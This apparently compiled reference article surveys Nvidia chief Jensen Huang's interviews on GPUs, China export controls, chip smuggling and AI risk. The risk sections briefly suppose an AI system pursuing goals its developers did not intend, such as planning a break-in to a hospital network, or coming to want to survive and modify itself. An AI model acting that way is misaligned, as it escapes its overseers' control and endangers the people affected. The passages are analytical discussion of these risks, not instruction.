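# Jensen Huang's long-form interviews on AI's future

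## Nvidia's chief executive and his first long interviews, 2022 to 2024

Jensen Huang is the president and chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run most of the world's advanced AI systems. Born in Taiwan in 1963, he moved to the United States at about ten, studied electrical engineering, and in 1993 founded Nvidia with two other engineers, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem, to make 3D graphics chips for video games. He has run it ever since, except for eleven days in November 2026. According to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026), he stepped down on 12 November and the board reinstated him on 23 November.

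Huang has no social media accounts and until recently rarely gave interviews, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Man Behind the World's Most Coveted Microchip* (2025). The fullest record of his views on AI, jobs, China and risk is therefore a series of long interviews that began in 2022, mostly with podcasters and newsletter writers.

### Chips, software and income

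Nvidia's main product is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, a chip that does many calculations at once. The journalist Stephen Witt, who wrote the Huang biography *The Thinking Machine*, estimated on the podcast EconTalk (2026) that about 3% of a classic Intel processor is active in any one clock cycle, compared with 30 or 40% of an Nvidia chip. GPUs are harder to program because the programmer has to split a problem into pieces that can run side by side, but when that is possible the speedup can be very large. In Stratechery's *An Interview With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Building the Omniverse Cloud*, from September 2022, Huang mentioned a quantum-computing simulator for Amazon that ran nine hundred times faster. The term "GPU" has also come to cover larger systems. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About AI's iPhone Moment*, from March 2023, he used it for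 a data-centre machine with eight linked chips and 35,000 components, weighing about 70 pounds.

CUDA is the software platform that lets people program Nvidia's chips for work other than graphics. Nvidia gives it away and makes its money on the hardware. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about Manufacturing Intelligence*, from March 2022, Huang explained that every Nvidia chip has to run CUDA because developers write for platforms that many people already own, and owners of old and new chips form a single audience only if both run the same programs. In Acquired's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, from October 2023, he put the number of CUDA GPUs at 250 to 300 million.

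Nvidia did not build CUDA with AI in mind. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, at the University of Toronto, trained an image-recognition program, AlexNet, on two retail gaming cards. AlexNet outperformed all earlier programs, and the field then developed around Nvidia's hardware, as Witt recounted in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*. Researchers had little old code to convert, so they wrote for CUDA from the start. Switching to a rival's chips now means rewriting much of that code. Witt told EconTalk that Nvidia had planned this lock-in, but added that many developers now also use Google's AI chip, the TPU. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy estimates that 80 to 90% of AI tools run on Nvidia hardware.

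For the quarter ending 25 October 2026, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about double the figure of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, or 93% of revenue. The company's income and Huang's personal fortune therefore depend on how much customers spend on compute, the calculating capacity needed to train and run AI models. This gives him a direct financial interest in most of the questions interviewers ask him, including how fast AI should advance and who should be allowed to buy AI chips.

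The main interviews are these:

| Date | Programme | Interviewer | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Stratechery | Ben Thompson | How GPUs became general-purpose computers |
| September 2022 | Stratechery | Ben Thompson | Simulation, cloud services, first China limits |
| March 2023 | Stratechery | Ben Thompson | ChatGPT and demand for compute |
| October 2023 | Acquired | Ben Gilbert and David Rosenthal | Company history, AI safety, jobs |
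| October 2024 | BG2 | Brad Gerstner and Clark Tang | Growth in the use of AI models |
| May 2025 | Stratechery | Ben Thompson | Export controls |
| September 2025 | BG2 | Brad Gerstner and Clark Tang | AI spending, OpenAI, China |
| December 2025 | The Joe Rogan Experience | Joe Rogan | AI risk and jobs |
| 2026 | Dwarkesh Podcast | Dwarkesh Patel | Chip sales to China |
| July to September 2026 | Axios, CBS, The Ezra Klein Show | Ezra Klein and others | Extinction and human control of AI |

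### Explaining GPUs, and the first limits on China

In his first three conversations with Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, Huang mostly explains how the hardware works. Early graphics chips, he said in March 2022, had a fixed sequence of steps built into them. That made them efficient, but he expected that such chips would one day be good enough for everybody, and then any company could make them. So Nvidia let programmers write their own instructions for the chip. The change was expensive because existing games didn't use the extra circuitry, and profit margins suffered until new software arrived. It also turned the GPU into a processor that could have some 10,000 small programs in progress at once, which is roughly what neural networks later needed.

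Thompson asked whether the path from games to AI had really been so straight. Huang replied that all of it "was done on purpose", but he also listed several mistakes. Witt, who interviewed Huang many times, told EconTalk that Huang tends to reshape the past to suit the story he is telling, and that the details of his anecdotes change. Witt still mostly agrees that the move was deliberate. Nvidia was looking for a branch of science that cheap parallel computing would transform, though it did not foresee AI in particular.

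In the March 2022 interview, Huang also gave an early version of a comparison he has used ever since, in which companies manufacture intelligence much as factories make goods. He said every company would eventually do this, with AI "augmenting humans with humans in the loop". He was using the phrase to describe how he expected people to use AI, not yet as a safety rule.

By September 2022 the US government had restricted sales of Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips to China, and Huang was calm about it. He said the limits applied to a specific combination of computing speed and the speed of the links between chips, which left Nvidia "plenty of envelope" to do business. Most Chinese customers, he said, could switch to compatible products below the threshold, and Nvidia would apply for licences for the rest. Thompson worried that the rule would give an entire market a reason to abandon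 CUDA. Huang did not take up the point, but a version of it later became central to his case against the controls.

Six months later, Nvidia was selling China the A800 and preparing the H800, versions of its top chips that it had physically altered to run slower. Huang told Thompson that they were still "the world's best" and complied with the restrictions. He said customers could still link them into large systems, but each added processor would contribute less and the gains would level off sooner. In both conversations he treated the restrictions as a fixed limit to design around and did not argue about whether they were wise.

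The bigger subject in March 2023 was ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November. Huang said it had made every executive he knew take notice of AI. He expected hundreds of millions of applications to follow, because people who could not program would be able to make their own by describing what they wanted.

### Acquired: safety and jobs

Gilbert and Rosenthal, whose podcast Acquired tells the histories of large companies, estimated that they had spent some 500 hours researching Nvidia before they met Huang. Much of the episode is about how he makes decisions. He recalled asking himself why AlexNet had worked, and concluding that Nvidia had come across a "universal function approximator", a program that can learn to predict almost anything from enough examples, even when nobody understands the causes. A shop, for instance, does not need to know why people who buy hot dogs also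 buy ketchup. Huang reasoned that if this was right, almost all software would one day be made this way, and the market would be far larger than the market for chips. He gave the example of a car, in which a chip is worth a little but a system that can drive is worth what people would pay for a chauffeur.

Near the end, Gilbert asked what could be done for people whose jobs AI would displace. Huang began with safety instead. For robots and self-driving cars, he pointed to established safety engineering, and for generated text and images, he named bias, false information and the rights of artists as concerns. He expected large language models to act more and more on their own, and wanted to keep a human in the loop. He said developers should avoid giving an AI the ability to "self-learn, improve, and change out in the wild". They should collect the data, train the model, test and validate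 it, and only then release it again.

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person approves a system's actions case by case. Huang was asking, more specifically, for people to stand between one version of a model and the next. He said the rule should hold for as long as it is sensible, which he thought would be a long time. He did not say who would decide when it had stopped being sensible, or what would happen to a developer who ignored it. *Book review*, a LessWrong forum post reviewing Witt's biography, found "a ray of hope" in a blunter 2023 version of the remark, but left open whether anyone could enforce such a rule.

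Huang took aviation as his model for safe design. An airliner has an autopilot, two pilots and air traffic control, and its designers rely on redundancy (more than one system for the same job) and diversity (systems that differ enough not to fail in the same way). He had described self-driving cars to Thompson in nearly the same terms, with several kinds of sensor and several algorithms checking the road. The comparison suits cars better than language models. An autopilot has a narrow task, and engineers know most of the ways it can go wrong. Two language models trained on similar text may well share the same faults, which would make the second a poor check on the first, but the hosts did not ask about this.

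Huang thought AI would more likely than not create jobs "in the near term", though he wondered aloud what near term meant. He argued that a company that becomes more productive also becomes more profitable, and would cut staff only if it had run out of things to do. Most companies, in his view, have not. They have ideas for new drugs, shops, films or forms of transport, and the extra profit pays for trying them, which takes people. As historical support, he said that industry is far larger than it was a thousand years ago because people kept having ideas.

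The argument depends on there being more ideas to pursue, a condition Huang stated himself. It also depends on the new work going to people rather than to more AI, and the later dispute about jobs is largely about whether it will. Huang conceded only that a net gain in jobs "doesn't guarantee that any one human doesn't get fired", and that a person would be more likely to lose a job to somebody who uses AI than to the AI itself. He advised everybody to learn to use AI. Rosenthal and Gilbert agreed with him, and Gilbert added that the pessimistic case fails because people are never satisfied with what they have.

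The press was more interested in Huang's answer to the last question, which was what company he would start if he were thirty again. He said, "I wouldn't do it." A week later, *Nvidia cofounder Jensen Huang says 'nobody in their right mind' would start* (Taylor, 2023) reported in *Fortune* that he was "adamant" on the point, and gave his reason, that building Nvidia had been a million times harder than he expected. But his point was more about ignorance than regret. He said that founders can begin because they do not know how hard it will be, and that he still plays that trick on himself. The article omits his comment to Acquired moments later that he was still enjoying himself immensely.

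A year later he made the jobs argument concrete on BG2, a podcast about technology and investing. He told the investor Brad Gerstner that he hoped Nvidia would one day have 50,000 employees and 100 million AI assistants, or 2,000 assistants for each person. Nvidia then employed around 30,000 people, so its human workforce would still grow. Huang also predicted that inference, which means running a trained model, would grow about a billionfold. OpenAI had just released a model that worked through a problem in many steps before it answered, and each step used compute. His prediction was in effect a forecast of demand for Nvidia's own chips, and it gave investors a reason to think that demand would continue after the big models had been trained.

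### Pressed on AI risk

Unlike these interviewers, Witt pushed Huang hard on whether AI could be dangerous to humanity. His biography of Huang, which won the FT and Schroders business book of the year award (Fortune, 2025), ends with an argument between the two men on the subject. Witt described the argument to David Remnick of the *New Yorker* on WNYC Studios in April 2025. He said he had raised the question in every interview, and Huang had been dismissive each time. To push him a little, Witt played a 1964 clip of the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke predicting that machines might become smarter than people. "Jensen started screaming at me," Witt said. Huang swore that he had never read Clarke's books. Witt found the anger puzzling, since Clarke had been an optimist as well.

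Huang's remark about Clarke is consistent with his telling Acquired in 2023 that he had never read a science-fiction book. When Witt retold the story on EconTalk in March 2026, he gave the screaming as an example of how Huang treats people in general, including employees, and called it "a little self-indulgent". The host, Russ Roberts, who had read the book, thought Huang was disgusted partly because he had heard the same warnings so many times, chiefly that AI would take every job and make people redundant. Witt has consistently said the outburst happened, but it is weak evidence of what Huang believes, because Huang also shouts about late chips.

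According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's summary of Witt's reporting, Huang believes there is "zero risk" in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On the radio, Witt described Huang's view differently. He said Huang thinks that Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google to warn about the technology, is "being ridiculous", and that arguing against AI is as pointless as arguing against electricity or agriculture. That is at least partly a claim that nobody can stop AI, which doesn't imply that it is safe. Huang had also told Acquired, before he said anything about jobs, that "we have to keep AI safe", which is hard to reconcile with a belief in "zero risk".

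A reviewer for the technology site Stuff agreed with Huang that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity, but thought the possibility deserved more consideration than he gave it, and noticed that Witt still seemed afraid at the end of the book. Witt said on EconTalk that people disagree because they start from different comparisons. Those who think of AI in economic terms, as Huang does, see a tool that raises productivity, and past tools have mostly turned out well. Some of the AI pioneers Witt interviewed think in biological terms, and in biology a new kind of organism has often destroyed much of what was there before it. Witt thinks who is right depends on whether AI systems can come to sustain themselves and want to survive. If developers followed Huang's rule against AI that changes itself in the wild, they would close off one way that could happen.

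## The case for selling AI chips to China, 2025 and 2026

In 2022 and 2023 Huang treated the American limits on chip sales to China, known as export controls, as something for his engineers to work around. By 2025 he was calling them a mistake. The controls changed every few months.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which would have limited AI chip sales to most countries. The rule was meant to stop chips sold elsewhere from ending up in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (2025). In April the Trump administration restricted the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China to fit the earlier limits, and in May it withdrew the diffusion rule. By September Trump had agreed to let H20 sales resume in return for a 15% payment to the US Treasury, but Beijing was keeping Nvidia out.

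Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a stronger chip. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) lists the terms as case-by-case licences from January 2026, a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States, and ten approved buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips Washington had allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland.

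In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips, about 2% of its revenue. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running the company in Huang's absence, said without giving a reason that it had stopped shipping them. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) noted that new US export rules had come out the day before. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Shipments were still stopped when Huang returned to his job later that month.

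### The platform argument

Huang's main argument, which he set out in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (May 2025), is about developers. As he had told Thompson in 2022, developers go where the users are, so every chip Nvidia sells draws more of them to CUDA. The applications on CUDA then get better, which sells more chips. Huang credits this loop with Nvidia's success. If Nvidia has to leave China, he said, the same loop will start there around someone else's chips, and Chinese companies will then export the result to the rest of the world. He wants the world to build its AI on the "American tech stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them.

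Huang said half the world's AI developers are in China, but earlier in the same conversation he had said that half the world's AI researchers *are Chinese*, and that many of them work at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. A Chinese researcher in San Francisco already writes for American platforms, so Nvidia stands to lose fewer developers than a figure of half suggests.

Huang also told Stratechery that the H20 restriction had forced Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion of inventory and give up $15 billion of sales, on which it would have paid perhaps $3 billion in tax. He put the whole Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, as big as Boeing. When Ben Thompson suggested that the end of the diffusion rule got him halfway to what he wanted, Huang said it was more like 10%.

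Thompson agreed with Huang "for the record" and is the best-informed defender of his position. Thompson had himself raised the danger to CUDA in 2022. His policy differs from Huang's in that he would sell China chips but restrict the machines that make them, which are easier to track than chips. This position is more consistent, because Chinese developers have a strong reason to stay with Nvidia if China cannot make good chips. Huang can't easily adopt it, because he says that China will make good chips whatever the United States does.

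### "Nanoseconds behind"

In September 2025 Huang returned to BG2, whose host, the investor Brad Gerstner, describes himself as part of the "risk capital" behind the industry. According to The Singju Post's transcript (2025), Huang said Nvidia had once held 95% of the Chinese market. He ridiculed the ideas that China could not build AI chips, could not manufacture and was two or three years behind, and said it was "nanoseconds behind us."

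Gerstner had compared AI to the atomic bomb, as something governments think they need to survive. Huang rejected the comparison, saying, "Nobody needs atomic bombs. Everybody needs AI." He sees AI as a new way of writing software that every country that uses computers will have to adopt. This explains why demand is so wide, but Huang did not address whether some uses of AI are dangerous enough to restrict, a question Patel would press.

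Huang said that the label "China hawk", which some in Washington use proudly, is "a badge of shame". He was talking about talent more than chips. Gerstner had heard from a Chinese researcher at an American lab that 90% of China's best AI graduates had wanted to come to the United States three years earlier, and that about 10 or 15% now did. Both figures are one person's guesses, but Huang thought the decline was real and called it an early sign of an "existential crisis".

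Gerstner then put to Huang the sceptic's view that he just wants to sell more chips. Huang replied that wanting America's economy to grow "doesn't make me wrong". That is logically fair, since someone with a stake in the outcome can still have a good argument. But the sceptic had accused him of wanting Nvidia to grow, and he answered as if that were the same as wanting America's economy to grow. His commercial interest matters most when he asks people to take his word for something, such as how many chips Huawei can make. Gerstner did not press him, and said that anybody who knew Huang knew he cared deeply about the country.

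Huang gave a more careful estimate in December 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025) he described AI as a "five-layer cake" and compared the two countries layer by layer:

| Layer | Huang's comparison |
|---|---|
| Energy | China has twice as much as the United States, and its supply is still growing |
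| Chips | The United States is "generations ahead" |
| Infrastructure | An American data centre takes about three years to build; China builds much faster |
| Models | The best American models are about six months ahead; China is well ahead in open models, which anyone can download |
| Applications | About 80% of Chinese people expect AI to do more good than harm; in the United States it is the other way round |

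"Generations ahead" on chips is very hard to reconcile with "nanoseconds", which Huang had said less than three months earlier in an answer largely about chips. On models, too, later estimates are closer to the CSIS version. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. His comparison leaves out models that American labs have not released, so the full lead may be longer. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in cyber, the area that most worries supporters of the controls. A lead of months is still short, and Huang was right to mock the idea of two or three years, at least for models.

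He also warned CSIS that China's chip industry doubles each year while the industry elsewhere grows by 20 to 30%, and that at those rates it "doesn't take long to catch up". A tenfold gap would close in about five years. But the computing power Nvidia supplies had been more than tripling each year, as Patel pointed out in *Jensen Huang*, the April 2026 episode of his podcast, so a rival that only doubled each year would fall further behind.

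### The dispute with Patel

Patel told Huang that he wasn't sure about the controls and that he liked to argue against his guests. He began with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had just announced but was withholding from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones across every major operating system and browser. Anthropic was giving American companies access first so they could fix their software.

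Patel argued from this that more compute would let a lab train such a model sooner, and by the estimates he had seen, China had about a tenth of America's compute. More compute would also let a lab run more copies of the model at once, and he considered a million automated hackers more dangerous than a thousand. He accepted that China would eventually have such a model, but he wanted defenders to have time to prepare first. He argued that any extra compute would help China, not that there was a critical amount it must never reach.

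Huang answered that China had passed the level Patel was worried about. He said Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary capacity, which China had plenty of. He said China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips, has abundant energy and half the world's AI researchers, and can connect more chips where its own are slower. He also argued that better algorithms save far more compute than better transistors do, which makes researchers the greater advantage.

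On safety, Huang said that American and Chinese researchers should be talking to each other and that the two countries should try to agree on "what not to use the AI for". He called this dialogue "glaringly missing". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, supported the talks but called them a naive answer to this particular problem. Governments already promise not to hack each other and do it anyway. Chinese labs also publish many of their models, so a promise from Beijing would not bind North Korea. Huang offered no way to check that anyone kept an agreement.

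### How many Huawei chips replace an H200?

Patel said that Huawei's 910C chip has a third to a half of the H200's speed, memory or memory bandwidth. "They use twice as many," Huang replied. On Patel's figures, matching 100,000 H200s would take 200,000 to 300,000 Huawei chips, so twice as many is the best case. The real number is probably higher, because chips working on the same problem have to exchange data, which wastes some of their capacity. Huang had told Thompson in 2023 that adding more of the slowed-down chips he then sold to China would bring diminishing returns. But he told Patel that Huawei is a networking company and connects its chips well.

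Spare electricity can help China make up for inefficient chips, but not for a shortage of them. If Huang is right that data centres there are "sitting completely empty, fully powered", then electricity is not the limit, and China can use every chip that arrives immediately. Patel made this point in the interview, and several of the critics Mowshowitz quotes thought that Huang had accidentally made the case for export controls.

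The question, then, is how many chips China can make, and the evidence is poor. Huang said that Huawei had shipped "millions" in a record year. Peter Wildeford, an analyst quoted by Mowshowitz, said that Huawei could meet only 1 to 4% of Chinese demand. He put its best chip at a third of the performance for 2.5 times the power cost, with a manufacturing yield (the share of chips that work) more than twelve times worse. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither man gave his data. For scale, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could do the work of 1.2 to 1.8 million Huawei chips, by Patel's ratio.

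### Two claims that seem to conflict

After several exchanges on this point, Patel told Huang that he seemed to be saying both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips are much better and that China would do exactly the same without Nvidia. Patel asked how both could be true.

Huang said it was obvious: "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have." This removes the contradiction, since Chinese labs could prefer Nvidia and still manage with Huawei. But if they manage less well, or later, with Huawei, then selling them Nvidia chips speeds them up, which is enough to support Patel's argument. Huang tried to avoid this conclusion by saying that his chips are better mainly because they are easier to program, but then conceded it: "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

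From there, the disagreement is about whether the benefits of selling outweigh the downsides, and Huang returns to the platform argument. He thinks it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek, the Chinese lab, released a model that ran on Huawei's chips first. Patel doubted that chips lock anybody in. He cited Anthropic, which runs its models on three kinds of chip, and Tesla and Apple, which sold plenty in China without stopping Chinese competitors. Huang replied that computing differs from cars because moving software to a new chip takes a great deal of work, and pointed to x86 and Arm, two processor designs that have kept their users for decades. Wildeford considered this Huang's strongest point but thought it worked against him, because the world is already committed to CUDA and Beijing will support Huawei whatever Nvidia sells.

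When Patel asked whether Huang would at least admit that selling compute to China had a potential downside, Huang responded by describing the downsides of not selling.

Most published verdicts went against Huang. Mowshowitz, who disclosed that he owns Nvidia shares, called the claim that China has all the chips it needs "Obvious Nonsense". He also objected, as Patel had not, that Nvidia sells every chip it can produce, so a chip that goes to China is one that an American company doesn't get. Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, thought that Huang made some important points but that his argument about compute was incoherent. Smith asked why anybody pays Nvidia's prices if a pile of cheap old chips does the job just as well. Huang had partly answered this in the interview by saying that American data centres are short of power and so will pay for efficiency, but that doesn't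 explain why Chinese companies want the chips too.

Sriram Krishnan, a Trump AI adviser whom Huang had praised on BG2, wrote that people's reactions depended on whether they expected AI to match or exceed human abilities within a few years, and that those who did sided with Patel. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that what Mythos could already do was reason enough to worry. Dean Ball, a policy writer enthusiastic about AI, regretted that Huang had argued so badly, because he thinks AI policy needs a serious case against export controls and that young researchers find it very hard to make one.

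Events since then have weakened both sides' arguments. Washington allowed the sales, but Beijing blocked most of them. In December 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Huang had told reporters that China would not accept "degraded" chips and that Nvidia should offer the most competitive ones it could. Yet Beijing held back even the H200, which was far more competitive than the H20, to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. The platform loop can't start if the Chinese government keeps the number of machines small. But the government does not seem desperate for compute if it leaves 600,000 chips in a warehouse, although Chinese companies may be.

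### Smuggling

Huang has changed his account of smuggling more than anything else he has said about China. On 17 May 2025, while Nvidia was seeking export licences, he told Bloomberg in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025) reported his reasons, which were that the hardware is too big to smuggle easily and that customers police themselves. A Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes, but Nvidia also sells chips that go into ordinary servers, which are much easier to move.

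In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had shut down a major smuggling network linked to China. The following March it charged three men connected with Super Micro, a server maker and Nvidia customer, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI servers into China. One of them was a co-founder of the company. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, then asked whether Huang's remarks had misled the officials who granted Nvidia its licences (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Huang told Super Micro to tighten its controls (Techstrong IT, 2026), but declined to testify at a Senate hearing in June. That month he told shareholders that data centres built with smuggled chips would fail because Nvidia would not support or repair them (The Next Web, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*, 2026).

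He finally testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, though his remarks in June had come close. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) noted that senators from both parties questioned him hard about what he had known.

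Huang said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He said the diversion happens later, after other companies have built the chips into computers and resold them. Nvidia has developed software to help locate its chips, but not every customer or country will accept it. Asked about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to customers linked to China's military, he said the end users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was "a real problem". Renting also gets around the export controls without moving any chips. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

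Warren accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify his sales to China. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Huang's 2025 statement could have been an honest mistake, but he spoke confidently about something he later said Nvidia finds very hard to see. The smuggling also counts against what he told Patel, because people don't risk smuggling billions of dollars' worth of servers into a country that already has all the compute it needs.

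At the hearing, Huang still argued for selling China older generations of chips wherever the US government allows it. Senator Katie Britt called that "totally unacceptable".

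## Risk and jobs: Joe Rogan and the interviews that followed, December 2025 to mid-2026

The comedian Joe Rogan, who hosts one of the world's most popular podcasts, interviewed Huang for about two hours in December 2025. Rogan said people might lose control of the AI they had built and no longer be "the apex species on the planet". TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan an 'AI doomsday is never...'* quotes Huang's reply: "I just think it's not going to happen." Huang then called it "extremely unlikely".

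Huang's answer does not contain the word "never" from that headline. He began with a flat denial and softened it a sentence later. The headline of Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Joe Rogan* (2025) gives nearly the opposite impression of the same conversation, that nobody "really knows" AI's endgame, and it is also fair. *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan* (Ticong, 2025) quotes Huang saying "I'm not sure" when Rogan asked where AI ultimately leads, and adding, "I don't think anybody really knows." According to the translated transcript in Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang's 10,000-Word Interview* (2025), Rogan was amazed that the head of Nvidia didn't know and asked who would.

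Huang expected AI progress to be gradual, "a click ahead, not a galaxy ahead", with the big developers moving at about the same pace, so that no single system could get far ahead of the rest. He also expected ordinary people to have hundreds of millions of AI agents guarding them, much as security companies now stop attacks that most people never notice. He accepted that some attacks would get through, and expected defenders to learn from them. These are decent reasons to doubt a sudden takeover by one rogue system, but they don't rule out a slower loss of control, in which companies and governments hand over one decision after another to systems that mostly work. Learning from failures also helps only when people can recover from them.

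Huang also predicted that within two or three years AI would probably be producing "90% of the world's knowledge". Gamepressure reported his view that it doesn't really matter whether knowledge comes from people or from AI. His forecast can't be checked, because nobody measures the world's knowledge. AI might well produce 90% of new *text* by 2028, but a model can write a thousand summaries of one experiment without adding to what anyone knows, and if it has misread the experiment, every summary will repeat the mistake.

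### Is more capable AI safer?

Huang's main safety argument was that developers use additional computing power to make AI safer. He told Rogan that AI had become about 100 times more capable in two years, and that developers had used the gain to make models more careful. According to Ticong, he said that models now break a problem down, check how sure they are of an answer and look into it further when they have doubts, so they make up fewer facts (hallucinate less). He compared this to cars, which have become more powerful but also safer because so much of their technology goes into braking and handling. He thought much of the next thousandfold gain in AI would also go toward safety.

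Rogan asked Huang whether by safety he meant accuracy, and Huang agreed that he meant a system that does what people expect of it. He made a similar argument on No Priors' *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the “AI Bubble”* (2026), saying that AI, like a car, first has to perform as advertised. By May 2026, he had shortened the argument to "technology that is better is safer" in the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026).

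Huang is right about many uses of AI. A model that looks up a drug dose is safer than one that guesses it. But how far developers have solved hallucination is disputed. After Huang discussed the problem on CNBC, The Decoder objected that it arises because language models work by probability, and that no technical breakthrough supported his claims.

But a perfectly accurate model could still be dangerous, because accuracy doesn't guarantee acceptable goals. A model that plans a break-in to a hospital's network, tests the plan and corrects its own mistakes is more dangerous than one that hallucinates, whether or not anyone asked for the break-in. If a system has picked up a goal its developers didn't intend, reasoning and self-checking will help it reach that goal. Rogan came close to this objection when he mentioned the fear that military AI would pursue an objective in ways no moral person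 would. Huang answered that he was glad the military was using AI.

Huang gave an example of how a useful skill can also be dangerous. At the Milken Institute, the CNBC presenter Becky Quick asked him about Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding security flaws. Huang said that Anthropic had designed it for coding, and that a model able to debug and test software can also look for vulnerabilities, "because it's just code".

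Huang's answer to Mythos was large numbers of cheap defenders. He wanted companies to run "swarms of white blood cells", open models trained to spot intruders and shut them out. He said companies could count on having more AI than an attacker, though not on having better AI. This is a serious proposal, and defenders probably do outnumber attackers. But if numbers decide the outcome, it matters how many models an attacker can run, which is why Patel had worried about chip sales to China a month earlier.

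Huang also brought up airliners, as he had on Acquired. This time the interviewer, Quick, objected that "the airplane can't decide to fly itself into the ground". Huang pointed to guardrails, the limits that developers put on a model's behaviour, and said they had improved a great deal in two years. He admitted that engineers cannot foresee every malfunction and have to find some by letting the public use the product, which he called "unfortunate but true". He also said self-driving cars should have to pass a test and get a licence, as human drivers do.

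Together, these remarks make a better argument than the slogan does. Technology gets safer when people use it, find the faults and fix them, and when regulators insist on tests. The history of cars fits this argument, since engineers had to work on brakes separately from engines, often after people had died.

### The complaint about doomers

Huang recorded his No Priors interview with the investors Sarah Guo and Elad Gil before Christmas, weeks after the Rogan episode, and it came out on 8 January 2026. He was noticeably angrier than he had been with Rogan. TechSpot quotes him saying that "very well-respected people" had "done a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative", meaning predictions of catastrophe that he thought belonged in science fiction. But he also said it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists entirely. He argued that if 90% of what people hear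 about AI is gloomy, they will be too scared to invest in making it safer.

He was harder on company heads who ask governments for more regulation. He called their intentions "deeply conflicted" and said they were obviously advocating for themselves. He named nobody, but TechSpot thought he was referring to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* pointed out that the AI boom had added nearly $100 billion to Huang's fortune.

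In March, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang said he had been surprised by "how deep the doomers were integrated into Washington D.C." He accused them of scaring policymakers who don't understand technology very well. He was most worried by polls showing that AI was becoming less popular with Americans. Europe invented much of the technology of the last industrial revolution, he said, but the United States pulled ahead by using it more. He feared that the United States would repeat Europe's mistake if Americans were frightened of AI.

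Ben Thompson, who was interviewing him, sympathised and said that people love to sound smart. Huang added two other motives, saying that frightening talk "helps them with their fundraising" and sometimes helps them "secure regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newcomers. Amodei had already answered the charge of regulatory capture in October 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made it against Anthropic. Amodei pointed out that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a law puts the burden on Anthropic and its largest rivals rather than on start-ups.

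The fundraising charge is harder to disprove, because warning that a product is dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful. But the charge doesn't fit Hinton, who left Google so he could speak freely. Nvidia had also invested in Anthropic, as Huang mentioned at the Milken Institute. And the people Huang calls doomers could give the same defense he gave Gerstner, that having a motive doesn't make someone wrong.

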